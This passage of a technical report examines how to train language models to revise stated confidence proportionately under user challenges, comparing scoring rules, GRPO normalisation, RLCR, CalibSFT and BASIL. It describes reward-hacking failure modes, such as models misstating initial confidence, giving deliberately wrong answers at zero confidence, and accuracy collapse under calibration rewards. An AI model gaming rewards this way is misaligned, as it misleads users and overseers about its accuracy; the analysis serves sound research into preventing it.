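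A simpler rule for writing targets, counting each source once, is correct when reports are copies, but when they are independent it would train a model to move too little. Shao and colleagues tested the rule as an instruction. When the reports were independent, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed it in all 744 worlds, and the mean squared distance between their answers and the exact posterior rose by 0.044, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.21 in probability. The instruction made Haiku's answers less accurate when the reports were independent and more accurate when they were copies.

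A reader cannot reliably tell from the reports alone how much they depend on one another. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, proves that identical reports can warrant different posteriors depending on where they came from, which the reader cannot see. Bara also had language-model agents write reports from synthetic documents, then combined the reports as though they were independent. The resulting uncertainty intervals contained the true value 94% of the time with one report from a single source, but only 26% of the time with 32 reports from that source.

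Similar wording is an unreliable guide to whether reports share a source. When Bara tested a method that grouped similar reports, it responded strongly to changes in the reports' style but hardly at all to a fourfold change in the number of underlying sources. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) reports that text-similarity models rated independent accounts of a news event nearly as close to the original article as rewrites of that article. A developer who builds the challenges can record where each piece of evidence came from instead of guessing.

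### Arguments that work for either side

Suppose that instead of citing a source, the user argues that the other town is larger because it has a railway junction, junctions attracted factories, and factories attracted people. Even if the argument is fluent and convincing, someone who believed the opposite could have written an equally good one about the first town's harbour. When a capable writer could produce such an argument whichever town is larger, its likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the model should barely change its probability.

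Experiments on people suggest that persuasiveness is a poor sign of truth. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked participants questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, then had them discuss some of the questions with a language model that argued for an assigned answer, right or wrong. In the first experiment, models with a record of good advice moved people's confidence towards the assigned answer by about 45 percentage points overall (40 people) and about 46 points when that answer was false (24 people), though these samples are small. Across all four experiments, true claims were more persuasive than false ones only when participants were already very confident in their own answer.

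Persuasive explanations can also mislead language models, even when the models know the answer. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested 14 models on questions about images, which they answered with 93% accuracy on average. The models rejected deliberately wrong answers 84% of the time, but only 77% of the time when the answers came with a persuasive explanation.

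An argument should move the model's probability more when the model can check it. A false claim has no valid proof, so a proof that the model has verified line by line should make it nearly certain of the conclusion. Redoing a calculation or looking up a quotation also counts if the check would probably have failed for a false claim. The developer should base the target change in probability on the result of the check, so a badly written argument with a sound calculation gets a larger change than an eloquent one without a sound calculation.

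Selection can also make good evidence count for little. A user might consult ten independent almanacs, each 75% accurate, and show the model one that disagrees with its answer. If the model is right, the chance that at least one of the ten disagrees is 1 − 0.75¹⁰ = 0.94. If the model is wrong, at least one is almost certain to disagree. The likelihood ratio is only 1.06, so the model should move from 0.80 to 0.79. If the user had chosen the same almanac before anyone opened it, the model should move to 0.57. A training example therefore needs to specify how the user obtained the evidence, because otherwise the target has no definite value.

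### Models as judges of evidential weight

If a model could estimate the weight of any message, a developer could produce targets for ordinary conversations at little cost. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) tested this on forecasting questions, such as whether a share price would rise. An agent searched the web in steps, and Murphy compared ways of updating the probability on the same sequence of search results. In the agent's usual method, a language model read each result and wrote a new probability with a short summary of the evidence. In the explicit method, a model judged only the weight of each result, and a formula updated the probability. The formula was Good's rule, except that it multiplied the sum of the weights by a constant, α, which shrinks the sum when α is below 1.

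Asking the model directly for the log likelihood ratio gave inflated weights, often with the wrong sign, so that evidence for an outcome counted against it. Murphy got better results by asking about each outcome in a separate call. The model assumed in one call that the event would happen and in the other that it would not, and each time it rated from 0 to 10 how typical the search result looked under that assumption. The weight is the logarithm of the ratio of the two ratings, with 0.5 added to each so that a rating of 0 cannot produce an infinite weight. Ratings of 8 and 2 give a ratio of 8.5/2.5 = 3.4, and the largest possible ratio is 21.

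Even these weights were far too large. Among the versions that improved on the starting forecast, the best α was between 0.05 and 0.35, so the formula worked best when it discarded at least 65% of each weight. Some of that reduction corrects for overlap between search results, which the sum counts more than once. Murphy scored forecasts on 80 questions with the Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √Brier score), where higher is better. The starting forecasts scored 63.1, the best version of the explicit method 65.7, and the agent's usual method 70.4. Murphy chose α on the same questions, which inflated the explicit method's score, but it was still well below the usual method's.

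Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, tested language models on evidence from real biology experiments. Each test presents a hypothesis, such as that a drug lowers the activity of a gene in a certain cell line, and then reveals up to 16 related results one at a time. The model gives a probability that the hypothesis is true before the first result and after each one. The researchers know the result of the experiment that directly tested the hypothesis but never show it to the model.

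Movement is measured in decibans, which are ten times the base-10 logarithm of the likelihood ratio. After 16 results, the models' average movement towards the truth ranged from 1.4 decibans (Claude Opus 5) to 4.4 decibans (Qwen3-30B, an open model, answering without reasoning), or likelihood ratios of about 1.4 and 2.7 to 1. On the log scale, the same evidence moved Qwen3-30B about three times as far as Claude Opus 5. The almanac's figure was 4.8 decibans, higher than any model's.

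Qwen3 moved its probabilities the most, but its Brier score without reasoning was 0.33, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always answering 0.50. Opus 5 scored 0.28.

To find the right size for each update, Igoe and colleagues compared updates that started from similar probabilities and checked how much more often the hypothesis proved true after the larger ones. They summarised the comparison as a slope, where 1 means that the updates are the right size on average and a lower value means that they are too large. Qwen3 without reasoning had a slope of 0.13, so its updates were about eight times too large. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also had slopes below 1. Opus 5 overreacted but moved little overall because its updates in the wrong direction cancelled updates in the right one. Random variation between a model's replies also lowers the slope, so the true overreaction is probably somewhat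 smaller.

Qwen3 also combined evidence inconsistently. The joint weight of a supporting and an opposing result should have equalled the sum of their separate weights, but without reasoning the model missed that sum by 7.5 decibans, which is more than the almanac's whole weight. Opus 5 gave too much weight to broad summaries that bore only indirectly on the hypothesis.

These tests used forecasts and biology rather than challenges from users, and newer models may do better. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that larger models' updates correlated more closely with those Bayes' theorem implies. But the correlation could be perfect even if every update were twice the right size, so this finding is only weak evidence that the targets would be accurate.

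A developer who uses a model as the judge should at least fit a shrinkage factor on cases with known outcomes. This corrects the average size of the judge's estimated shifts in probability, but not shifts in the wrong direction. It is probably safer to ask the judge narrower questions, such as whether two reports share a source or whether a calculation is correct, and compute the challenge's weight from the answers.

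### Using the model's answer without pressure

The model's answer without pressure is a convenient target because it requires no likelihoods. If the model gives a probability of 0.57 after reading the almanac in a neutral prompt and 0.35 when an angry user quotes it, the difference measures the effect of the pressure. Some methods for training against capitulation use such baselines.

But the model may misjudge the almanac in the neutral prompt too. If its probability falls to 0.40 there, rewarding it for matching that answer teaches it to overreact consistently. How the evidence is presented also matters. Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, gave four small open models the same 160 words of evidence either as one record or split into four. Splitting the text raised its influence on the answer by 10 to 33 percentage points.

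Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, found a similar problem with coin tosses. They gave nine open models 64 tosses, either as a full record or as a summary of the counts, then added new tosses to see how firmly each model held its estimate. The original tosses should have counted as 64 observations, but they counted as 20 to 53 with the full record and 9 to 151 with the summary. The largest models were no closer to 64 than the smallest. When the counts were first written out in a reasoning step, the range was 58 to 67 with either format.

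So a developer who uses this kind of target should let the model reason before it answers, and average its answers over several layouts of the same evidence. The developer should also check the reasoning, because the models in Li and colleagues' test followed the written counts even when the counts were wrong.

### Learning from outcomes alone

Developers who train a model on outcomes don't have to decide how much weight each message deserves. Igoe and colleagues trained Qwen3 by reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 minus the Brier score, without telling it how much any single result should count. Its slope rose from 0.13 to 0.89, close to the correct value of 1, and its error in combining a supporting and an opposing result fell from 7.5 decibans to less than 1.

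But a model can forecast well and still update by the wrong amount. Igoe and colleagues also turned the same model into a classifier, which outputs a probability directly instead of writing it as text, and trained it on the same outcomes with the log score. It had the best Brier score, 0.177, but a slope of only 0.41. A developer who trains on outcomes therefore still has to measure the updates separately.

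Single outcomes are also very noisy. Suppose one model correctly lowers its probability to 0.57 after reading the almanac, while another ignores it and stays at 0.80. The original answer is right 57% of the time, and in those cases the model that ignored the evidence gets the better Brier score. The model that updated still has the better average score because the other model does much worse in the remaining 43% of cases, but it takes about 75 questions like this for the average difference to reach twice its standard error.

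The choice of training conversations determines how far the model learns to move its probability after a challenge. In real use, people probably question wrong answers more often than right ones. If users send "are you sure?" after 90% of wrong answers and 30% of right ones, the question has a likelihood ratio of 3 against the answer, the same as the almanac. A model trained on those conversations would learn to lower its probability from 0.80 to 0.57 whenever it reads the question, which would be correct for those users. But it would make the same drop for someone who asks the question after every answer. To prevent this, the developer has to send the question at the same rate after right and wrong answers.

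## Building the reward from proper scoring rules

A developer who has the outcomes of many questions, or a target posterior for each challenge, can base the reward on the Brier score. The reward is then highest when the model moves from 0.80 to 0.57 after reading the almanac, and lower when it stays at 0.80 or drops to 0.20, so the developer doesn't need a separate penalty for capitulation or stubbornness.

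### What a wrong probability costs

Let p be the true probability of a claim, meaning that a share p of the claims for which the model has equally good evidence turn out true. The model reports q. With probability p the claim is true and the Brier score is (1−q)². With probability 1−p it is false and the score is q². The expected score is therefore

p(1−q)² + (1−p)q² = p(1−p) + (q−p)².

The term p(1−p) comes from uncertainty about the claim itself, and changing q cannot reduce it. The term (q−p)² is the extra penalty for reporting q instead of p. It is zero only when q = p, which proves that the Brier score is a proper scoring rule. The penalty grows with the square of the error in either direction.

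After the almanac, p is 4/7, or 0.571, and the unavoidable part is 0.245.

| Report after the almanac | Expected Brier score | Cost of the error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 (ignores the almanac) | 0.297 | 0.052 |
| 0.57 (proportional) | 0.245 | 0 |
| 0.51 | 0.249 | 0.004 |
| 0.20 (collapses) | 0.383 | 0.138 |

If the user only asks "are you sure?", p remains 0.80, and a model that drops to 0.57 anyway also receives a penalty of 0.052. The same rule therefore penalizes both ignoring the almanac and giving way to pressure without evidence.

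For the log score, the expected loss from reporting q instead of p is p ln(p/q) + (1−p) ln((1−p)/(1−q)), which is also zero only at q = p. The loss is 0.134 for staying at 0.80 and 0.332 for dropping to 0.20. The two rules differ most near 0 and 1. Suppose a model at 0.99 ignores the almanac when it should move to 0.97. Its Brier loss is about 140 times smaller than the loss from ignoring the almanac at 0.80, while its log loss is only about 11 times smaller. The log score therefore gives a stronger training signal for claims that the model holds firmly, but its penalty has no upper limit, so a report of 1.0 on a false claim receives an infinite penalty unless the developer caps it.

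Small changes to the formula can make the best report q differ from the probability p. If the penalty is the distance between the report and the outcome, rather than the square of that distance, the expected penalty is p + q(1−2p). Whenever p is above one half, this falls as q rises, so the best report after the almanac would be 1.0.

Psychologists tested similar payoffs on people in the 1960s. Edwards (1965), in *Human Processing of Equivocal Information*, describes experiments in which volunteers judged, for example, what share of the poker chips in a bag were red. Their probabilities usually moved less than Bayes' rule required, a form of stubbornness that Edwards called conservatism. Phillips and Edwards (1966), in *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task*, compared several payoffs. People learned more with a payoff than without one, and they were less conservative under a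 log payoff than under a quadratic one, the type that includes the Brier score. The improper linear payoff brought estimates closest to Bayes' rule but also caused considerable overestimation. Perhaps a payoff that rewards exaggeration partly offset people's habit of moving too little. A proper rule gives the right report the highest expected score, but it does not ensure that the forecaster finds that report.

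### Which report to score

In a conversation with a challenge, the model reports its confidence in the same claim twice, as q₀ before the challenge and q₁ after it. Let y be 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, and let t be the developer's target posterior, if there is one. There are four simple ways to build a reward from these numbers.

| Reward | Formula | Best first report | Best final report |
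|---|---|---|---|
| Final score | −(q₁−y)² | Any | True posterior |
| Both scores | −(q₀−y)² − (q₁−y)² | True probability before the challenge | True posterior |
| Improvement | (q₀−y)² − (q₁−y)² | 0 or 1, whichever is further from the truth | True posterior |
| Target distance | −(q₁−t)² | Any, if t is fixed in advance | t |

The final score trains the confidence that matters most to a user who reads only the end of the conversation, but it does not constrain the first report. A model that moves from 0.99 to 0.57 gets the same reward as one that moves from 0.80 to 0.57, even though the first model's change is far larger than the almanac warrants.

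Scoring both reports fixes this. Each report scores best when it matches the evidence available at the time, so the change between them is also right and needs no separate reward. The developer has to include conversations in which the almanac agreed with the model as well as those in which it disagreed. The model's first answer is right in just 57% of the disagreements, so if the developer kept only those, the model would learn to report 0.57 before it sees the almanac's answer. In the example, agreements make up 65% of all conversations and the model's first answer is right in 92% of them, which brings the average back to 0.80.

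The challenge also must not depend on the first report. If a simulated user shows the census document only when the model sounds very sure, the model can gain by overstating its initial confidence, because the document will improve its final score.

Target distance can be computed without knowing the outcome. When the target is exact, this reward has the same average as the final score, apart from the constant p(1−p), so both favour the same report. Random errors in the target do less harm than systematic ones, because penalising squared distance in probability trains the model to report the average target. This does not hold for distances in log-odds. If a noisy judge gives a target of 0.50 half the time and 0.98 the other half, the average target is 0.74, but penalising squared distance in log-odds would train the model to report 0.875.

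*SanSi* (Gan, Lee and Kang, 2026) trained a small model towards target probabilities in this way. The model reads a text and a question and returns a probability for each listed option. The target was certainty where one option was correct, equal probabilities where the text lacked the necessary evidence, and the annotators' split where a crowd had labelled the item. The training loss added the log score to the Brier score, since the target probabilities optimise both. In 93.5% of comparisons, the trained model gave higher confidence to an item that contained its key evidence than to one that lacked it. However, these probabilities came from the output layer, and the model never had to write them down.

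Target distance also has a loophole if the developer calculates t from the model's first report. Bayes' rule moves extreme probabilities very little, so a model that first reports 0.999 has a target of 0.997 after the almanac. If it ignores the almanac and stays at 0.999, it misses the target by only 0.002. To prevent this, the developer can score the first report against outcomes, or calculate the target from a calibrated probability that the model being trained cannot change.

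### Why paying for improvement alone fails

Rewarding the model when a challenge brings its probability closer to the truth also encourages it to misstate its first probability, even though such a reward looks like the most direct way to teach updating.

Suppose the true probability before the challenge is p₀. The part of the reward that depends on the first report, q₀, has expected value p₀(1−p₀) + (q₀−p₀)². This is the same expected Brier penalty as before, but it is now added to the reward instead of subtracted. Any first report other than p₀ therefore gives a higher expected reward than p₀ does, and the report furthest from p₀ gives the highest.

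In the two-town example, a model that reports correctly throughout improves its Brier score by an average of 0.028 when it consults the almanac, across both the cases where the almanac agrees and those where it disagrees. If it first reports 0 instead of 0.80 and then gives the correct posterior, it earns an extra 0.64, more than twenty times as much. A model also earns 0.64 if it starts at 0 and rises to 0.80 after reading "are you sure?", which contains no evidence, while one that stays at 0.80 earns nothing. So the reward trains the model to make a large change after a message without evidence.

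Training in small steps may not find the dishonest first report with the highest reward, but it still moves the model in the wrong direction. If the model first reports 0.97 when 0.80 would be right, the reward pushes that report towards 1.0. The problem is worse with the log score, because the expected reward grows without limit as the first report approaches 0.

One fix is to penalize the first report's error as well. The developer subtracts w(q₀−y)² from the improvement reward, which leaves a weighted sum of two ordinary scores, with weight w−1 on the first report and 1 on the final one. For the reward to be safe, w must be greater than 1, because at exactly 1 the first report drops out and only the final score remains. At w = 2, the two scores count equally.

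The other repair is to take the first report from a frozen copy of the model, so that the model being trained cannot affect q₀. This removes the incentive to misstate q₀, but subtracting the first report's score then adds nothing to a reward based on the final score alone. If all the replies that GRPO compares follow the same frozen report, that report's score is the same for each of them and cancels when GRPO subtracts the group's average. The developer can still use the improvement as a measurement.

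Rewarding improvement does work in a market scoring rule, which Hanson proposed in *Combinatorial Information Market Design* as a way to combine many people's information. Participants take turns changing a public probability, and each receives the score of their new report minus the score of the report it replaced. Someone else made the replaced report, so a participant cannot gain by distorting it and does best by reporting the probability they believe. The mechanism acts as a simple scoring rule with one participant and, with many, as an automated market maker, a program that is always ready to trade.

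A participant who moves twice in a row is rewarded for both moves. The score of the first report is added in the first reward and subtracted in the second, so it cancels out of the total. A model rewarded only for improvement receives just the second reward, so it gains from a bad first report.

### How many outcomes it takes to see an error

Single outcomes are noisy, and smaller errors in a reported probability take more outcomes to detect. If one model reports the correct probability p and another reports p + e on the same questions, the difference between their Brier scores averages e² per question. Its standard deviation is 2e√(p(1−p)), which is much larger than e² when e is small. The average difference equals one standard error after 4p(1−p)/e² questions. Reaching two standard errors, a common minimum for calling a difference real, takes four times as many.

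| Error in a report near 0.57 | Questions for one standard error | Questions for two |
|---|---|---|
| 0.23 (ignoring the almanac) | 19 | 75 |
| 0.10 | 98 | 392 |
| 0.05 | 392 | 1,567 |
| 0.02 | 2,449 | 9,796 |

With a known target, one question is enough to reveal an error of 0.05. Switching to the log score doesn't help, because it needs almost as many outcomes to detect small errors. More replies to the same question don't help either, because they all share one outcome. A training set of 20,000 questions spread equally over 100 kinds of challenge has only 200 questions of each kind. Models can apply what they learn from one kind to another, so the shortage is probably less severe than this count suggests.

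The same noise appears inside GRPO. Suppose three replies to the almanac report 0.80, 0.57 and 0.51. If the original answer was right, 0.80 gets the best Brier score, and if it was wrong, 0.51 does. The correct report, 0.57, never gets the best score within a group like this and does best only on average over many questions.

GRPO can remove even that advantage because it usually divides rewards by the group's standard deviation after subtracting their average. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He et al., 2026) shows that when a group contains only two distinct rewards, the result depends only on how many replies got each one, not on how far apart the rewards are.

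In a group with one reply at 0.80 and one at 0.57, the 0.80 reply scores 0.14 higher when the answer is right, which happens 57% of the time. When the answer is wrong, the 0.57 reply scores 0.31 higher, so its average score is higher. But GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which makes every gap the same size, and the 0.80 reply then comes out ahead because it scores higher more often. The reward is still proper, but the training now favours overconfidence. A developer who trains on outcomes should therefore subtract the average and leave out the division. This problem doesn't arise with an exact target, because the 0.57 reply scores higher every time.

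### Rewarding an answer and its confidence together

So far the claim has been fixed, but in ordinary training the model also chooses its answer, so a reward for confidence can affect which answer it gives. If the reward is the Brier score alone, the model can get a perfect score by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and reporting a confidence of 0.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, saw this happen. They rewarded a model only for calibration, and its accuracy fell to 0% as it learned to give empty or trivial answers with no confidence. Their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), adds a reward for being correct. If c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

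c − (q−c)².

The added term doesn't depend on q, so the model still does best by reporting its true chance p of being correct. Its expected reward is then p − p(1−p) = p². Since p² rises with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct, so the reward encourages both calibration and accuracy.

The log score lacks the second property. If an answer has probability p of being correct and the model reports p as its confidence, the expected reward is p + p ln p + (1−p) ln(1−p). This is negative when p is below about 0.65, while a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 receives a reward of 0. Even an answer with a 57% chance of being correct has an expected reward of −0.11, so the model would get a higher reward by answering wrongly on purpose. A larger bonus for correctness lowers this threshold but never removes it, because the log penalty has no limit.

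Damani and colleagues compared the Brier score and the log score on a toy task. The model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next draw. It could also answer −1, which was never correct, with a confidence of 0. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 10,000 examples with each rule. With the Brier score, the model predicted 34.4% of the draws correctly, and its average calibration error was 2 percentage points. With the log score, it answered −1 almost every time, and its accuracy and calibration error were both 0.

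They then repeated the comparison on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions that require combining information from several paragraphs. The log version did not collapse there, and it reached 59.5% accuracy, compared with 62.1% for the Brier version. The toy prompt had told the model about the useless answer, which probably made the trick easier to find. The proof shows which behaviour the reward favours, but a particular training run may never learn it.

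On the same questions, a model trained only for correctness reached 63.0% accuracy, less than one point above RLCR. RLCR cut the calibration error from 37 points to 3. On six other datasets, its error was 21 points, compared with 46 for correctness training, so it was still poorly calibrated on unfamiliar questions. Damani and colleagues removed GRPO's division by the standard deviation, and their questions contained no challenges.

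A challenge to a fixed claim doesn't need the correctness bonus. When the question is always "What is the probability that the first town has more people?", the model cannot choose an easier claim, so either proper rule is safe. The model can choose one if it writes its own first answer during training. If the developer then scores its confidence in that answer twice, with bare pressure between the two reports, a correctness bonus of 1 gives an expected reward of p − 2p(1−p), which is negative for every p between 0 and 0.5. The model would then gain by answering hard questions wrongly on purpose. A bonus of at least 2 prevents this for two Brier scores, or the developer can use first answers from a frozen model.

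### Keeping right answers ahead of wrong ones

Although RLCR in theory rewards the best answer most, the incentive is weak on hard questions. An answer with a 10% chance of being correct has an expected reward of at most 0.01, hardly more than the 0 that a deliberately wrong answer can earn. If the model hasn't yet learned to lower its confidence and states 0.90, the same answer has an expected reward of −0.63, much worse than giving up.

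Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, trace the problem to an overlap in the rewards, because correct and wrong answers both receive 0 when the confidence q is 0. They tested two ways to separate the rewards for correct and wrong answers in models that search a copy of Wikipedia before answering. One multiplies the Brier penalty by 1/3, so a correct answer receives at least 2/3. The other, the margin-separated calibration reward, gives 1 + β₁(1−(1−q)²) for a correct answer and −β₂q² for a wrong one, so correct answers receive at least 1 and wrong ones at most 0.

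The results below are for Qwen2.5-3B on Natural Questions, a set of questions that people typed into a search engine.

| Reward | Accuracy | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 43.1% | 53 |
| RLCR, full Brier penalty | 22.3% | 9 |
| RLCR, one-third penalty | 44.5% | 31 |
| Margin-separated | 45.5% | 30 |

Full RLCR gave by far the best calibration but roughly halved accuracy, which Xuan and colleagues interpreted as reward hacking. The larger Qwen2.5-7B instead became more accurate on the same questions under full RLCR, but its accuracy on unfamiliar factual questions fell from 40.7% to 24.4%. Both separated rewards kept accuracy close to or above that of correctness training in most tests, but gave weaker calibration than full RLCR.

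The margin-separated reward is proper only if β₁ and β₂ are equal. In that case, it is the same as RLCR with a Brier penalty of weight β/(1+β), up to a constant factor, so a β of 0.5 reproduces the one-third version. If the two differ, the report that maximizes expected reward has odds of β₁/β₂ times the true odds. With β₁ twice as large as β₂, a model whose true posterior is 0.57 would learn to report 0.73. A developer who tunes these weights separately to improve accuracy could build in a constant error that looks like stubbornness after every challenge.

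### Probabilities that the model never tries

Reinforcement learning can only reward confidence levels that the model states. Wang, Luo and colleagues (*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, 2026) sampled answers to mathematics questions from three open models and found that fewer than 5% of the stated confidences were below 0.5. The models mostly stated one of a few high values, even when their answers were wrong.

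When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, the model mostly shifted between the few confidence values it already used. Its calibration error fell, but its confidence became no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. After training, its success rate was 39.1% lower on a hard mathematics test than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

The cause is how training updates the model's choice between confidence values. If the model writes value i with probability πᵢ, the gradient that raises or lowers this probability is πᵢ(uᵢ − J), where uᵢ is the expected reward for that value and J is the model's current average reward. A rarely used value therefore gets a tiny gradient even if it is the best one. For example, if a model writes 0.80 in 99% of its replies to the almanac and 0.57 in the other 1%, the gradient towards 0.57 is about 25 times smaller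 than if it wrote each value half the time.

Wang and colleagues also show that if a model never reports a value within δ of the true probability, its expected Brier score is at least δ² higher than if it reported the true probability. In the almanac example, the true probability after the almanac is 0.57, so a model that never reports anything between 0.47 and 0.67 has an expected score at least 0.01 higher.

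Their remedy, CalibSFT, is a stage of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. They sample 50 answers from the model for each question and set each answer's target confidence to the average of the model's success rate on that question and the answer's correctness (1 or 0). If the model gets a question right 60% of the time, the target is 0.30 for a wrong answer and 0.80 for a right one. They then draw equal numbers of examples for every target value, so that training covers the whole scale. The loss includes the stated confidence in all of these examples but the reasoning only in those with correct answers. Adding this stage improved calibration in all five reinforcement learning methods they tried, with similar accuracy. A developer could apply the same idea to challenges by using target posteriors spread evenly from 0 to 1.

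Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) avoid sampling in *ConfTuner*. The model reads the question and its answer, and ConfTuner takes the probability the model assigns to each confidence value from 0 to 100. The loss is the average Brier score of these values, weighted by their probabilities. The researchers prove that the expected loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the value closest to the true chance that the answer is correct. On HotpotQA, ConfTuner reduced the calibration error of Llama 3.1 8B from 48 points to 4. Because the loss includes every value, it removes the noise from sampling one. But its gradient has the same factor πᵢ, so probabilities that start near zero still change slowly. The noise in the outcomes also remains.

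A coarse scale is a milder form of the same problem. He and colleagues found that every confidence from the RLCR model they examined was a multiple of 0.1, although the prompt allowed more decimals. Rounding 0.57 to 0.6 worsens the expected Brier score by less than 0.001. But evidence of 1.2 to 1 against an answer at 0.80 should lower it to 0.77, which rounds back to 0.8, so the model appears not to respond to weak evidence. Asking for a whole-number percentage and including training targets between multiples of 0.1 might correct this.

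### What the score means for a user's decisions

Users often have to decide whether to rely on an answer, and different users require different levels of confidence. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, show that the RLCR reward can be derived from such decisions. Suppose a user relies on an answer only if the model's stated confidence q is at least t. The model receives a reward of 1 if the user relies on a correct answer, −1 if the user relies on a wrong one, and 2t − 1 if the user sets the answer aside. Averaging this reward over all thresholds t from 0 to 1, with equal weight, gives 2qc − q², where c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. This is the RLCR reward in another form.

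This shows what the loss of 0.052 means for users. If the model stays at 0.80 when the true probability is 0.57, users with thresholds between those two numbers rely on an answer they should have set aside. A user with threshold t loses 2(t−0.57) on average, and adding this up over the affected thresholds gives (0.80−0.57)². If the model drops to 0.20 instead, users with thresholds between 0.20 and 0.57 lose because they set aside an answer they should have used.

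Choosing a scoring rule therefore also means choosing which users count most. When Wu and colleagues put more weight on thresholds near 0 and 1, the average became a form of the log score. Any weighting gives a proper rule if it gives some weight to every range of thresholds. So a developer whose users mostly act at 90% confidence can weight errors around that level more heavily without rewarding false reports.

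A developer can also put the threshold in the prompt and train the model to answer or abstain directly. Wu and colleagues tried this with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −t/(1−t) for a wrong answer, so answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the chance of being correct is above t. The model hardly responded to the threshold. He and colleagues attribute the failure partly to GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which removes the difference between a small penalty and a large one. They also point out that the penalty grows without limit as t approaches 1, so a few examples with high thresholds can dominate training.

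They removed the division and gradually scaled down the rewards at high thresholds, which leaves the best decision unchanged. With these changes, Qwen3-4B learned to follow the threshold. Averaged over eight tests, it abstained on about 19% of questions at a threshold of 0.1 and 49% at 0.9, while the accuracy of its answers rose from about 68% to 81%, still below the 90% it was supposed to reach. When they restored the division, the model again behaved almost identically at every threshold.

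He and colleagues did not challenge the model's answers, but the same reward could apply after a challenge. If the threshold is 0.70, a model with confidence 0.80 should answer, then abstain once the almanac lowers its confidence to 0.57. That change shows only that its confidence fell below 0.70. By repeating the question at many thresholds, a developer could find the threshold at which the model stops answering, and check that this threshold falls from 0.80 to 0.57 after the almanac and stays at 0.80 after "are you sure?"

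## Training a model to match a known correct probability

Training a language model towards a posterior that researchers can calculate is the most direct test of whether it can learn to move its probability by the right amount. Recent experiments took this posterior either from the model's own estimates or from a program with access to the process that generated the evidence.

### Targets from the model's own estimates

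Of these experiments, BASIL is the most similar to a user disputing an answer. In BASIL, Atwell and colleagues measured how far a stated opinion moves a model's probability, then trained a small model to follow Bayes' rule instead. They asked how an unfinished conversation would end, whether an action in a short story was moral, and whether a behaviour would be acceptable in a given country.

For each outcome X and piece of evidence E, the model stated how probable X was without the evidence, and how probable E would be if X were true and if it were false. These three numbers give the posterior that the model should report:

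P*(X|E) = P(E|X)P(X) / [P(E|X)P(X) + P(E|not X)(1 − P(X))].

The model also reported its posterior directly, and its Bayesian error is the gap between that report and the formula's result.

The researchers asked for the direct posterior with three prompts. The neutral prompt contains only the evidence. The third-party prompt adds that a named person believes X will happen, and the user prompt replaces the name with "I". The total shift is the change in log-odds from the neutral prompt to the user prompt. The change from the neutral prompt to the third-party prompt is the response to somebody's opinion, and the rest of the shift is the extra response to the opinion being the user's.

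BASIL's target is the same for all three prompts, so it gives the user's opinion no weight. This is correct for bare pressure but not for users who tend to be right. If people who state such an opinion are right 60% of the time, the opinion has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, and a model that assigns the opposite view a probability of 0.80 should lower it to 0.73. A model that matched BASIL's target exactly would wrongly ignore those users' opinions.

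### What 600 examples changed

Atwell and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 1B, a one-billion-parameter model, in two ways. For BayesSFT, they selected the 200 neutral-prompt answers on each task that came closest to the formula (600 in all) and fine-tuned the model to give those posteriors under all three prompts. This selection keeps the model's worst errors out of the targets. It may also favour evidence that hardly matters, because a model matches the formula whenever it correctly leaves its probability unchanged.

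BayesDPO trains the model on pairs of posteriors and marks the one closer to the formula's value as preferred. The standard DPO loss ignores how much closer it is. If the target is 0.57, preferring 0.56 to 0.50 counts as much as preferring 0.56 to 0.05.

The table shows the average shift towards the stated opinion, in log-odds. The researchers asked for the probability either once or five times with some randomness in the replies. (The two parts do not always add up exactly to the total.)

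| Replies | Shift | Before training | BayesSFT | BayesDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Total | 1.16 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| One | Somebody's opinion | −0.04 | 0.66 | 0.29 |
| One | Extra for the user's | 1.16 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Five | Total | 0.51 | 0.77 | 0.34 |
| Five | Somebody's opinion | 0.17 | 0.56 | 0.18 |
| Five | Extra for the user's | 0.35 | 0.22 | 0.16 |

A shift of 1.16 is slightly more than the almanac warrants. If a user merely said "I believe the other town is larger", such a model's confidence would fall from 0.80 to 0.56. After BayesSFT it would fall to 0.65, and after BayesDPO to 0.67. Both are improvements, but a model that had fully learned the target would stay at 0.80.

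BayesSFT removed nearly all of the user's special influence, but the model began to respond strongly to a named stranger. It looks like a success with the single-reply method but a failure with the five-reply method, where the total shift rose from 0.51 to 0.77. BayesDPO reduced the total shift with both methods, so its result is more reliable.

Both kinds of training also reduced the average squared Bayesian error under all three prompts in the five-reply test. The tests used the same three tasks as the training, so they do not show whether the model would update better on other tasks.

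### Consistent but wrong

A model can follow Bayes' rule and still start from bad estimates. If it estimates that the almanac is right 95% of the time, the rule lowers its probability from 0.80 to 0.17, which is as far as the census document should move it. If it assigns the almanac's report the same probability whichever town is larger, it stays at 0.80 and is just as consistent. In BASIL, the targets came from the model's estimates before training, so the model could not change them. If a developer recalculated the targets during training, the model could match them by adjusting its likelihoods to fit whatever posterior it already reports.

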